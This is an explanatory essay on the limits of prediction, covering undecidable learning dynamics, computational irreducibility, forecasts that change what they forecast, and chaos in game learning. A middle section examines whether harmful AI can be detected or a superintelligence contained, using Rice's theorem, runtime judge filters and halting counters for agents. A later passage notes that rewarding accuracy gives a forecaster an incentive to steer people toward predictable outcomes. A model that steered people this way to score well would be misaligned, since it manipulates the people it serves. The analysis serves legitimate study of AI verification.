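The proof starts from equations that Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas built in their work on fluids. The motion they describe, on a 17-dimensional sphere, simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. Andrade and colleagues extended the equations to the surrounding space and shifted them so that every coordinate stayed positive. They then turned these equations into a game with roughly one action for each distinct term. They took this last step from their earlier paper *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (2021), in which they built the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system, inside a game.

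In the finished game, the payoff table acts as the universal machine, the players' starting probabilities encode a program and its input, and entering a certain region of strategies represents halting with a particular output. No procedure can determine, for every starting point and region, whether play will ever enter that region.

The game is extremely contrived. The proof guarantees that one exists with at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ actions (the researchers say the true minimum is probably much smaller), and it requires exact probabilities and continuous time. For the ordinary multiplicative weights update, which works in rounds, the approximation error can grow exponentially. Andrade and colleagues showed only that, for any fixed number of computing steps, a small enough learning rate lets the update simulate every machine whose outcome is settled within that many steps, and anyone can decide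 those cases by running the machine. They left open whether the update can simulate a Turing machine without such a bound, and they note that undecidability may not arise for particular games and learning rules. The theorem gives no reason to think that the two roads pose an undecidable question.

They also conclude that it is undecidable in general whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because convergence is a special case of reaching a region. That inference needs another step, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. For example, we can decide whether a program halts within a thousand steps. To prove the claim, one would have to construct the game so that the halting region consists of equilibria, and the theorem about reaching regions doesn't do that by itself.

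### Computational irreducibility

Undecidability concerns whether a system will ever do something. The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a different limit, which applies to forecasts for a specific time. He calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps faster than by working through every step. The state of such a system at any finite time can still be computed, but the forecast would arrive no sooner than the event unless the forecaster's computer ran faster than the system.

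Wolfram suggested that people find complex systems so hard to understand because these systems are irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can replace simulating them step by step. For most systems, irreducibility is a conjecture, because proving it requires ruling out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. A system that looks random may still have one. The logistic map at r = 4 looks random, but if it starts at sin²θ, its state after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ).

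Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and from numerical experiments Wolfram hypothesised that most of the complicated-looking ones are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of a proof of irreducibility for only one of them, rule 110, which can simulate a Turing machine.

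They then looked for simpler descriptions of all 256 rules by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks, giving each block a single value, and searching for a new rule that would predict those values exactly. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. If its cells are divided into blocks of three, and a block counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, then three steps of rule 146 correspond to one step of rule 128. Under rule 128, a block stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A run of ten such blocks therefore loses one from each end at every step and vanishes after five steps, or 15 steps of rule 146. This feature is predictable even if the small-scale pattern is irreducible.

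Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules. That number overstates how much became predictable, because in many cases the new rule was as complicated as the old one. For rule 110, the one proven case, their simple description amounts to noting that the pattern 01010 can appear only at the start. Their results refute the inference that nothing useful about an irreducible system is predictable, but they do not show that a given irreducible system will have a predictable feature that anyone cares about.

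### Rice's theorem and the verification of AI

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost everything that programs do. He proved that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, not how it is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes, for example, that an algorithm can easily check whether a machine has at most 100 internal states.

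Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to AI. For any program T and input I, they construct a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful to people. The new program is harmful exactly when T halts on I. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such detector can exist. They conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, can be contained.

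The proof rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "not shown to be safe". Such a detector could reject every program that contains the harmful routine, including those that would never run it. Its mistakes would make it less useful, but they would not let a harmful program through. Engineers already take a similar approach when they verify restricted kinds of program, such as some used for train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs could not do what people would want from a superintelligence, which would have to be written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. That may be so, but it is a claim about which programs are useful, and computability theory does not establish it. Some programs written in a general-purpose language are easy to verify, such as one that only prints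 "hello".

*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that full alignment is mathematically impossible for any system that can simulate a Turing machine, so misalignment is inevitable. The paper relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, it leaves some true statements unprovable. It argues that a general AI will meet such statements and have to fall back on heuristics, with unpredictable results, and that any system of constraints placed on the AI will be incomplete in the same way.

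An AI could be safe even if no one can prove it, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* makes this distinction. A system can also be unpredictable in general and still have a property that we can prove. For example, a program could run any computation but pass its result through a final stage that can print only "yes" or "no". No procedure can always determine which word will appear, or whether one will, but we can be certain that the program will never print "maybe".

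### Building only what can be checked

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) argues from Rice's theorem that no one can verify an arbitrary AI. It concludes that developers should build AI only from parts and operations they have proved safe, and should make sure that the AI always halts.

The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* describes a check for neural networks that always halt, as many do because they perform a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and test each output with a "judge function" that returns true or false. This makes the problem decidable, but the check is hopelessly slow, since even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs. Cleverer methods help with some networks, but *AI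 Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that the general problem is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, in which information flows one way from input to output, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Melo and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative, which is to run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any output it rejects with a harmless one. The system's final outputs are then guaranteed to pass the judge. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing a judge function that captures human values. To decide whether an email or a trade will cause harm, the judge must also predict how the world will respond, so it still has to solve part of the prediction problem.

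The guarantee can also fail when a developer runs the network in a loop, as when a language model acts as an agent and takes one action after another. Each output may pass the judge even if the whole sequence never ends. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes the agent's behaviour decidable, but they stress that it doesn't make the agent aligned. It also limits what the agent can do. If an operator restarts the agent every morning with the previous day's notes, the series of runs is also a loop, and the counter would have to cover it too.

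### Can an agent compute its own horizon?

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) tries to combine Gödel's theorem with the formula for the prediction horizon of a chaotic system. He imagines an agent with a reasoning system and a predictor of limited precision, and defines its horizon as one that holds for every starting state. He argues that no such agent can compute its own horizon for every chaotic environment.

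He only sketches a proof, and the sketch is missing a crucial step. He says that the calculation is related to the halting problem, but he doesn't show how to turn an arbitrary program into an environment whose horizon would reveal whether the program halts. Without that step, he hasn't proved undecidability. Moore provides a comparable translation with his mirrors, as do Alfonseca and colleagues with their harmful program.

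Chaos makes the horizon, the first moment when the error exceeds the tolerance, easier to compute. If the error could stay small forever, a search for that moment might never end. In a chaotic system the error eventually exceeds any small tolerance, so the search ends, provided that the agent knows the system's law and can simulate it more precisely than its predictor does. For the logistic map, a one-line calculation gave a horizon of about 30 steps.

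It is more plausible to make a related claim, that no procedure can determine for every system, chaotic or not, whether its horizon is finite. But if that is true, the halting problem is enough to explain it without chaos. Ganguly also suggests that the errors language models accumulate in long chains of reasoning may reflect these limits, though he calls this illustrative rather than empirical. He gives no way to distinguish these errors from ones that better training would remove.

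## Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast

Publishing a forecast often changes how people behave, though it has no effect on a system such as a cellular automaton. A forecaster can sometimes allow for this effect, so a published forecast can still be correct. In 1928, however, the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that the effect made economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, he argued that a forecast published with enough authority invalidates itself by causing economic activity that alters the outcome.

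### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose a pollster finds that 60 per cent of voters would support a proposal if nobody published a forecast. If she announces that a share p will support it, some voters react against the likely winner, and support becomes

R(p) = 0.6 − 0.2(p − 0.5)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that support becomes R(p) = 0.7 − 0.2p after a forecaster announces a forecast of p. If she announces 60 per cent, support falls to 58 per cent and she is wrong. To find a forecast that will be right, she sets R(p) equal to p, which gives 1.2p = 0.7, or p ≈ 0.583 (58.3 per cent).

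In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, studying prices, and Herbert Simon, studying elections, showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast. In an election, let R(p) be the share of voters who support a candidate after a pollster publicly forecasts a share of p. Since any share lies between 0 and 1, the gap R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. If the gap changes without jumps, it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

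The argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make the reaction jump. Suppose support is 55 per cent after any forecast below 50 per cent, and 45 per cent after any forecast of 50 per cent or more. Every forecast below 50 per cent is then too low and every other forecast is too high, so the pollster cannot announce a correct one.

Critics of Simon objected that real reactions to a forecast are never continuous, since votes come in whole numbers. But if voters change their minds at different forecast values, each jump is only one vote, and some forecast will be within one vote of the truth. A large jump occurs only if many people react to the same forecast value, as they might to the 50 per cent that decides an election.

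When a small change in the forecast causes a large jump in the outcome, a forecaster can still be right on average by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who learns from repeated trials can meet strict standards of calibration, meaning that forecasts match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. In the example, she could announce 49.9 per cent half the time and 50.1 per cent the other half. Her forecasts and the resulting support would both average 50 per cent, but each forecast would be about five points out, because 49.9 leads to 55 and 50.1 leads to 45. When Perdomo applies his theorem to a finite list of tests, he requires tests that vary continuously with the forecast, and such tests give nearly the same result for 49.9 and 50.1. His theorem does answer Morgenstern, but it doesn't provide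 a single forecast that comes true in cases where none exists.

Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find a correct forecast, even when one exists, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction R, including how far people will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

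### Traffic jams and bank runs

Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits. If they all believe a forecast of a jam on the main road, they take the side road and the forecast defeats itself. (The El Farol bar problem, in which people want to visit a bar only when it is fairly empty, works in the same way.)

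Bank depositors are trackers, an example Palacio-Vera takes from the sociologist Robert Merton's 1948 work. If depositors believe everyone else is about to withdraw their money, they withdraw theirs too. A forecast of a run would therefore fulfil itself, and so would a forecast of calm. Before any announcement, there may be no fact about the depositors that settles which will happen. In Palacio-Vera's model, a forecaster whom everybody believes can then make a correct public forecast even though no correct private one was possible.

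The reverse happens when people only partly believe a forecast. Suppose a forecaster knows that the outcome will be half of whatever she announces. If she announces that seven eighths of people will cooperate, only seven sixteenths will. Her public forecast is wrong, though she could have privately predicted the correct figure. Accuracy is also a poor measure of a forecaster's merit when outcomes follow forecasts, because someone who causes a bank run by predicting it still counts as accurate.

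### Agents who do the opposite

If a driver hears a radio forecast of which road they will take and always takes the other one, no announced forecast can be right. A friend who writes down a forecast and keeps it hidden can be. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that hiding the forecast isn't enough if the driver has all the data, laws and computing power that the friend has. The driver can then work out what the friend has written and do the opposite.

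David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both people could finish their calculations. The friend has to predict what the driver will do, and the driver has to reproduce the friend's forecast, so each needs more time the more the other calculates. There may be no pair of time limits that gives both of them enough time. If only the friend finishes, the hidden forecast can be correct, but if the driver has time to reproduce the friend's forecast, the friend may never have had time to complete one.

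Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers returned to the puzzle in 2010 and traced it to the forecaster's position inside the world being predicted. A prediction made there is a physical event that itself affects what happens next. A fully deterministic driver can therefore act against the radio forecast, and doing so is not evidence of free will or chance.

David Wolpert's work on the physical limits of inference, published in its final form in 2008, gives a related result for two forecasters. Suppose two devices answer yes-or-no questions, and an operator can set each one to any of its questions, whatever the setting of the other. The devices cannot both be able to answer every question about the other's answer correctly. If they could, the operator could set the first to "Will the second device's answer be yes?" and the second to "Will the first device's answer be no?" If the first answers yes,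 it is right only if the second also answers yes, but then the second is wrong. If the first answers no, it is right only if the second also answers no, and the second is wrong again.

The proof uses no physics and assumes no limit on either device's speed or memory. It doesn't rule out one device predicting the other perfectly, or both being right about everything except a few questions of this kind.

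### Matching pennies with unknown tastes

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, show that players in an ordinary market or game can refute a forecast even when they are only trying to win, not to refute it for its own sake.

Foster and Young's main example is matching pennies. Each day Ann and Ben both show a coin. Ann wins if the coins match, and Ben wins if they differ. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1 for each player, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Each can then predict the other's probabilities but not the other's next coin. For Foster and Young, a good forecast only has to get the probabilities right.

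The prizes are now ice cream, milk shakes, drinks or crisps, depending on which coins come up. Neither player knows exactly how much the other likes each prize. We assume for now that both are myopic, meaning they care only about today's round.

1. Suppose Ann predicts that Ben will probably show tails. Her best reply is to show tails for certain. If Ben is a good forecaster he expects this, so he shows heads, and Ann's prediction was bad. The same thing happens whichever player and whichever side of the coin we start with. If both forecasts are good, at least one player must be randomising.
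2. A perfectly rational player randomises only when both choices have exactly the same expected value. Suppose that winning is worth 0.99 to Ben when he shows heads and 1.02 when he shows tails, and that losing always costs him 1. His two choices are equally good only if he thinks Ann will show heads with a probability of exactly 199/401, or about 0.496.
3. Ben bases his forecast on past play. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories, so his forecasting method can have produced at most that many different forecasts. Each forecast would make him indifferent only if his tastes satisfied one exact equation. If nature draws his tastes at random from a continuous range, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

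So neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them makes a bad forecast. Foster and Young credit the third step to earlier work by Jordan.

The proof is harder for players who care about the future, because they might settle into a predictable pattern of threats and rewards. Foster and Young rule this out by supposing that both players learn to predict, and deriving a contradiction. Both players must then forecast well over some long stretch of rounds. Each can secure an average payoff of about zero by tossing the coin, and the two payoffs add up to about zero, so neither can expect much more than zero. But if Ann were nearly certain to show heads in some round, Ben would foresee it, take a sure win and toss his coin from then on, which would earn him noticeably more than zero. Both must therefore randomise throughout the stretch. This means Ann must be indifferent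 between showing heads every time and showing tails every time, which again happens only for tastes that have probability zero.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

The theorem covers two-player games that are close to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It also requires that every equilibrium of the exact zero-sum game use every action with positive probability. The same two players repeat the game forever and see every past action. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only their own payoffs. They discount future payoffs, exactly maximise their expected payoffs given their forecasts, and learn about each other only from observed actions. Foster and Young do not restrict the players' initial beliefs or how they learn.

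Under these conditions, for almost all payoffs, the probability is one that at least one player never learns to predict. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young extend the theorem to some larger games. For an arbitrary finite game with normally distributed changes to the payoffs, they prove only that the failure has a positive probability, which could be tiny.

Their abstract describes the forecasts as substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time". They define learning to predict as having the average squared error of one's forecasts shrink to zero over the rounds. A player can meet this definition despite occasional bad forecasts, but fails if the errors never become rare or small enough for the average to approach zero. The theorem doesn't specify how often these errors occur or how large they are. A manuscript version of the paper made the stronger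 claim that someone is badly wrong in almost every period, which fits the myopic case better than the general one.

It is the players who fail to predict each other. When Ann and Ben are myopic, an outsider who knew their tastes and forecasting methods could predict every coin they play, since neither ever randomises. If Ann and Ben knew each other's tastes, they could calculate the equilibrium. The theorem is therefore a logical limit on learning a rational opponent's intentions from actions alone, and it might not apply if the players had other kinds of data.

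### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a much more optimistic conclusion in 1993. They considered rational players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies for the whole repeated game and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, then with probability one, the players learn to predict future play, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

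John Nachbar argued in 1997 that this condition is hard to meet, even though a probability of one in a billion is enough. Suppose that Ann and Ben each believe the other is tossing a biased coin, and try to learn the bias. Each player's best reply is then to show heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. Trying to learn the bias has led both to play something more complicated than a biased coin, so each player's beliefs exclude the other's true strategy.

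*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example in which the grain of truth condition does hold. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains from defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the players consider only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever". Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the best reply is also a strategy of this form. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the condition fails because the best reply is no longer among the strategies considered.

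The two theorems are consistent. If Ann's beliefs gave some probability to Ben's real strategy, she would learn to predict him. Foster and Young's result therefore implies that, in their games and for almost all payoffs, whatever the players believe, at least one of them gives zero probability to the other's real strategy.

### Players who are almost rational

In 2003, Foster and Young avoided the limits of their own theorem by giving up exact rationality. In their model, players hold a hypothesis about how their opponents behave, occasionally test it against recent play, and pick a new one at random when the test fails. They also respond imperfectly, so when two actions are nearly equally good, they are only slightly more likely to choose the better one. If the tests and responses are suitably tuned, play is close to an equilibrium most of the time, and the players' forecasts are approximately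 right.

Ben's tastes show why the small imperfection matters so much. If he thinks Ann is equally likely to show heads or tails, tails is better for him by 0.015, so a perfectly rational Ben shows it every time. Under one common formula for imperfect response, he shows tails with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d/τ)), where d is the advantage of tails and τ measures how imprecise he is. With τ = 0.1, Ben shows tails about 54 per cent of the time. He loses less than a hundredth of a prize per round by doing so, and Ann can now learn his probabilities. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out because it depends on a degree of precision that no real player has. However, learning through a random search for good hypotheses may take a very long time.

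Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* keeps the players rational but changes the source of their forecasts. All the players choose their actions using one public, weakly calibrated forecast of play. The overall frequencies of play then approach a mixture of Nash equilibria. Such a forecast can be right on average without being right about a given round, as with the pollster who alternates between 49.9 and 50.1.

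### Reflective oracles

Another approach gives the players enough computing power to reason about each other exactly. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that they can't do this just by simulating each other, because if program A simulates program B and B simulates A, neither simulation ever ends. A program that could always predict others would also allow a liar's paradox, "if I return 1, then return 0, otherwise return 1", which is a variant of program D from the halting problem.

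A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids both problems by randomising. A program can ask it whether some program will output 1 with a probability greater than p, and the program in question may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer correctly when the true probability is above or below p. When the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer at random. (It has similar freedom with programs that never produce an output.)

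A program can ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then do the opposite. The oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. In this borderline case, either answer is allowed. The solution is a fixed point, like the pollster's 58.3 per cent, and randomising removes the jump that would have prevented one.

Leike and colleagues used such oracles to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies to a broad range of beliefs about the class. A player who reasons about this class therefore has a grain of truth even against equally powerful opponents. When the players know the rules of their environment, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies and play approaches an equilibrium.

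A grain of truth does not guarantee that players approach equilibrium in an unknown environment, because a player may avoid an action that might do permanent harm and so never find out that it was safe. Leike and colleagues proved that players approach equilibrium in any unknown computable environment if they use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops these methods for both known and unknown games and constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices.

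None of this contradicts Foster and Young's theorem, which does not cover a set of payoffs that has probability zero. The payoffs that a computer program could specify exactly form such a set, because there are only countably many programs.

No program can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues showed that one such oracle is "limit computable", which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually come as close as we like to each correct answer. Nothing in the program's output shows when the guesses have become good enough, so a player who has to act by a deadline can use the latest guess but can't know how wrong it is. The construction proves that ideal reasoners can predict one another without contradiction, but it gives real players no method for doing so.

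### Models that change their own data

Morgenstern's problem now arises in practice in machine learning. If a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this performative prediction. They describe it with a "distribution map", which gives the data that people would generate in response to each model a company might deploy.

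Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest results. The pollster could do the same by announcing the previous result as her next forecast. Her forecasts would then be 60, 58, 58.4 and 58.32 per cent, converging on 58.33. She does not need to know the reaction R, provided that she can repeat the forecast under the same conditions. This partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection. But if voters react more strongly, with −1.5 in place of −0.2 in the formula, her forecasts are 60, 45, 67.5, 34 and 84 per cent. A forecast of 54 per cent would be correct, but each retraining moves her further from it.

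Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2020. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of the model's error, and γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

If the pollster uses squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast changes support by less than one point.

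When retraining converges, it reaches a "performatively stable" model, which is the best possible model for the data it generates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model, even if a different model would do better on the data that model would produce. Suppose an event always happens with exactly the announced probability. A forecast of 50 per cent is then perfectly calibrated and stable but gives no information about any single case, while a forecast of 100 per cent is also calibrated and is never wrong. Perdomo proves that a fully calibrated forecaster can in this way have the largest error of all the alternatives.

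A forecaster can thus reduce error either by learning what people do or by steering them towards something easier to predict. Rewarding accuracy gives the forecaster an incentive to steer. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses training procedures that avoid this incentive by treating the outcome as fixed while choosing the forecast. These procedures still lead to forecasts that come true, but which forecast they reach depends on accidents such as the starting point, not on a preference for some outcomes over others.

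The problem gets harder when several models influence the same people. Piliouras and Yu, in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study n predictors whose combined forecasts push the outcome the other way, each with strength λ. All of them adjust their models by a relative of the multiplicative weights update, at a learning rate η. For any fixed n and λ, the predictors converge to a stable point if η is small enough. For any fixed η, they become chaotic if nλ is large enough. The proof draws on the mathematics of routing games like the two roads. (It establishes Li–Yorke chaos, in which many pairs of trajectories repeatedly come close together and move apart again, a different test from a positive Lyapunov exponent.)

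A simpler rule shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that n traffic services each move their forecast a fraction η of the way towards the latest result, and that the result falls by λ for every unit in each service's forecast. If all of them start with the same forecast, each round multiplies their error by

1 − η(1 + nλ)

With λ = 0.15 and services that move all the way (η = 1), five services multiply the error by −0.75 each time and converge. Eight services multiply it by −1.2, so under this rule their overshoots grow without limit. If the eight services move only halfway (η = 0.5), the factor is −0.1 and they converge quickly. Piliouras and Yu's rule keeps the models within bounds, so strong overshooting can produce irregular motion instead of unlimited growth.

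Their toy model assumes linear influence and identical learning rules, and it doesn't establish that real navigation apps or banks are near the threshold. It does show that a learning rate that is safe for one service may be too high when seven others enter the market, a risk no single forecaster can detect by testing only its own model.

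## Learning agents that never settle into equilibrium

Like the traffic services, players in a game often learn from the latest results, repeating what has worked and dropping what hasn't. If this kind of learning always ended in a Nash equilibrium, a forecaster could predict the outcome just by solving the game, without considering how the players learn.

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) gives the common defence of assuming equilibrium as "the players will eventually get there". Sometimes they do. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) points out that young children soon discover the equilibrium of tic-tac-toe, which is a draw. But tic-tac-toe has only 765 positions, while chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ and nobody knows its equilibrium. Complicated games also tend to have many equilibria, so predicting that players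 will reach an equilibrium doesn't specify which one.

The defence seems strongest in zero-sum games. John von Neumann proved that each player in such a game has a strategy that secures the best guaranteed payoff. These strategies form an equilibrium, and a computer can find them quickly. Since the 1950s, theorists have shown that under many learning rules, players' average play approaches equilibrium, but their play from one round to the next may not.

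### Matching pennies, round by round

Ann and Ben play again, but now each win is worth 1 and each loss −1. Ann wins when the coins match. In equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. Let x be Ann's probability of choosing heads and y be Ben's.

Suppose both players use the multiplicative weights update, here in a version that multiplies each action's weight by exp(ε · payoff) after every round. To keep chance out of it, we let each round stand for many tosses, so that the players respond to each other's probabilities and not to single coins. Heads then earns Ann 2y − 1 on average, and tails earns her the negative of that. The change is simplest in terms of the log-odds of heads, ln(x/(1 − x)), which are zero at an even chance:

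Ann's log-odds rise by 2ε(2y − 1)

Ben's log-odds fall by 2ε(2x − 1)

With ε = 0.5, which makes the arithmetic easy, and a start slightly away from equilibrium, play goes like this:

| Rounds played | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's chance of heads (%) | 60 | 58 | 46 | 30 | 35 | 57 | 84 |
| Ben's chance of heads (%) | 50 | 40 | 35 | 51 | 70 | 78 | 53 |

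Ann favours heads at first, so Ben, who wants to differ, moves towards tails. Ann follows him to tails, Ben moves back to heads, and Ann follows him again. The cycle repeats, and the swings grow. Ann starts 10 points from equilibrium. She is 20 points away after seven rounds, when Ben is next close to an even chance, and 34 points away after 14 rounds.

Near the equilibrium, the players spiral outward because each step is at about right angles to the line from the equilibrium to their current position. If u and v are the two players' log-odds, one round takes (u, v) to about (u + εv, v − εu). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of about 1 + ε² in each round. A smaller learning rate slows the spiral but does not stop it.

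A forecaster who predicted the equilibrium would be wrong about Ann by 34 percentage points after 14 rounds. A forecaster who knew the starting odds and the learning rule could have calculated the 84 per cent exactly. So far this is a practical limit, because the error comes from using equilibrium as the model.

### How long a better forecast lasts

The better forecaster will have some error in the starting odds. In *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (2019), Cheung and Piliouras studied how fast such errors grow by following regions of possible starting states instead of single trajectories. They described the state by each action's accumulated payoff, which determines the strategies. In matching pennies, Ann's log-odds equal her starting log-odds plus ε times the difference between her two accumulated payoffs.

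One round of matching pennies multiplies the area of a tiny patch of log-odds by

1 + 16ε² · x(1 − x) · y(1 − y)

Each round multiplies the area of a small patch of states by a factor that is greater than 1 whenever both players randomise and equals 1 + ε² at equilibrium, where ε is the learning rate. Near the equilibrium, a patch doubles in area in about 70 rounds with ε = 0.1 and about 7,000 with ε = 0.01. Exponential growth in area requires exponential stretching in at least one direction, so some states that began close together end up far apart. Cheung and Piliouras conclude that the Lyapunov time, which is the time a tiny gap takes to double, is at most of order 1/ε². Halving the learning rate quadruples this bound.

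The same argument works for every two-player zero-sum game except trivial ones, in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. For small ε, each round multiplies volume by about 1 + Cε², where C is the variance of the part of the payoff that depends on the combination of the two choices and not on either choice alone. The growth therefore comes from the interaction between the players. Cheung and Piliouras extend the result to a wider family of no-regret rules, to players who use different rules or learning rates, and to networks of many players.

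Lyapunov chaos here means that the gaps between nearby points double regularly. A chaotic system in the usual sense also stays within bounds, but accumulated payoffs are unbounded. Gaps also double regularly in a simple outward spiral, which is easy to forecast because the error grows only in proportion to the spiral's size.

The exponential growth can't last either, because each round changes the accumulated payoffs by a limited amount. Over a long time, a region's volume can grow only as a power of the number of rounds. Cheung and Piliouras prove exponential growth only while every action keeps some minimum probability, and play does not continue to meet that condition. Earlier papers by Bailey and Piliouras and by Cheung had shown that, in games like matching pennies, play drifts towards the edge of the strategy space, where at least one player almost always chooses the same action. If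 both players show heads 99 per cent of the time, the region grows more than 600 times more slowly than at the centre.

The proof shows that play moves away from the equilibrium and that small differences in the starting point have a growing effect as it does, but it doesn't show that the players' strategies wander unpredictably forever.

### Chaos in the strategies themselves

Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so a proof or simulation of chaos in the strategies would be stronger evidence. Matching pennies cannot be chaotic in continuous time, because its state is two numbers, x and y, and paths in a plane cannot cross. Each path therefore has to approach a resting point, a cycle or a combination of the two. This argument does not rule out chaos in rock-paper-scissors, where each player has two probabilities to choose freely and the state consists of four numbers.

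In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer simulated players who used the replicator dynamics in a class of rock-paper-scissors games. According to Cheung and Piliouras, the three researchers found chaos in the zero-sum games of this class. Andrade and colleagues also produced chaos in the strategies by building a Lorenz attractor inside a two-player game.

### Learning in random games

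Examples like these show that chaos can happen, but somebody chose them because it did. Galla and Farmer wanted to know what is typical, so they generated games at random. Their two players had 50 moves each. A computer drew every payoff from a normal distribution and then kept the table fixed while the players learned. After each round, each player updated a score for every move:

new score = (1 − α) · old score + expected payoff

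The player then chose each move with a probability proportional to exp(β · score). The intensity of choice, β, is the same as the learning rate. The memory loss, α, is the share of the old score that a player forgets in each round, and α = 0 gives the multiplicative weights update. A third number, Γ, measures how the two players' payoffs are related, and is −1 in a zero-sum game and 0 when the payoffs are unrelated.

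With β at 0.01, play usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. It usually went into cycles or chaos when the payoffs were unrelated and the players had long memories. Galla and Farmer identified these dynamics by calculating Lyapunov exponents. In the most complex runs, a move would be highly probable for a short time, and then its probability could fall as low as 10⁻⁷².

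Galla and Farmer also measured the dimension of each attractor, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe motion on it. If the dimension is low, an observer who does not know the payoffs can search the record for a time when play looked similar and predict that the same thing will follow. If it is high, no record of reasonable length contains a close enough match. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on past play, but they tested only one family of learning rules, and a different rule would produce different play.

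### Adding players

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, ran the same kind of experiment with two to five players. The size of the payoff tables limited the games they could test, since the table for a game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion entries. They gave each player 50 moves in two-player games but only four in five-player games. For each setting they tried 500 random starts and ran the game for up to 500,000 steps.

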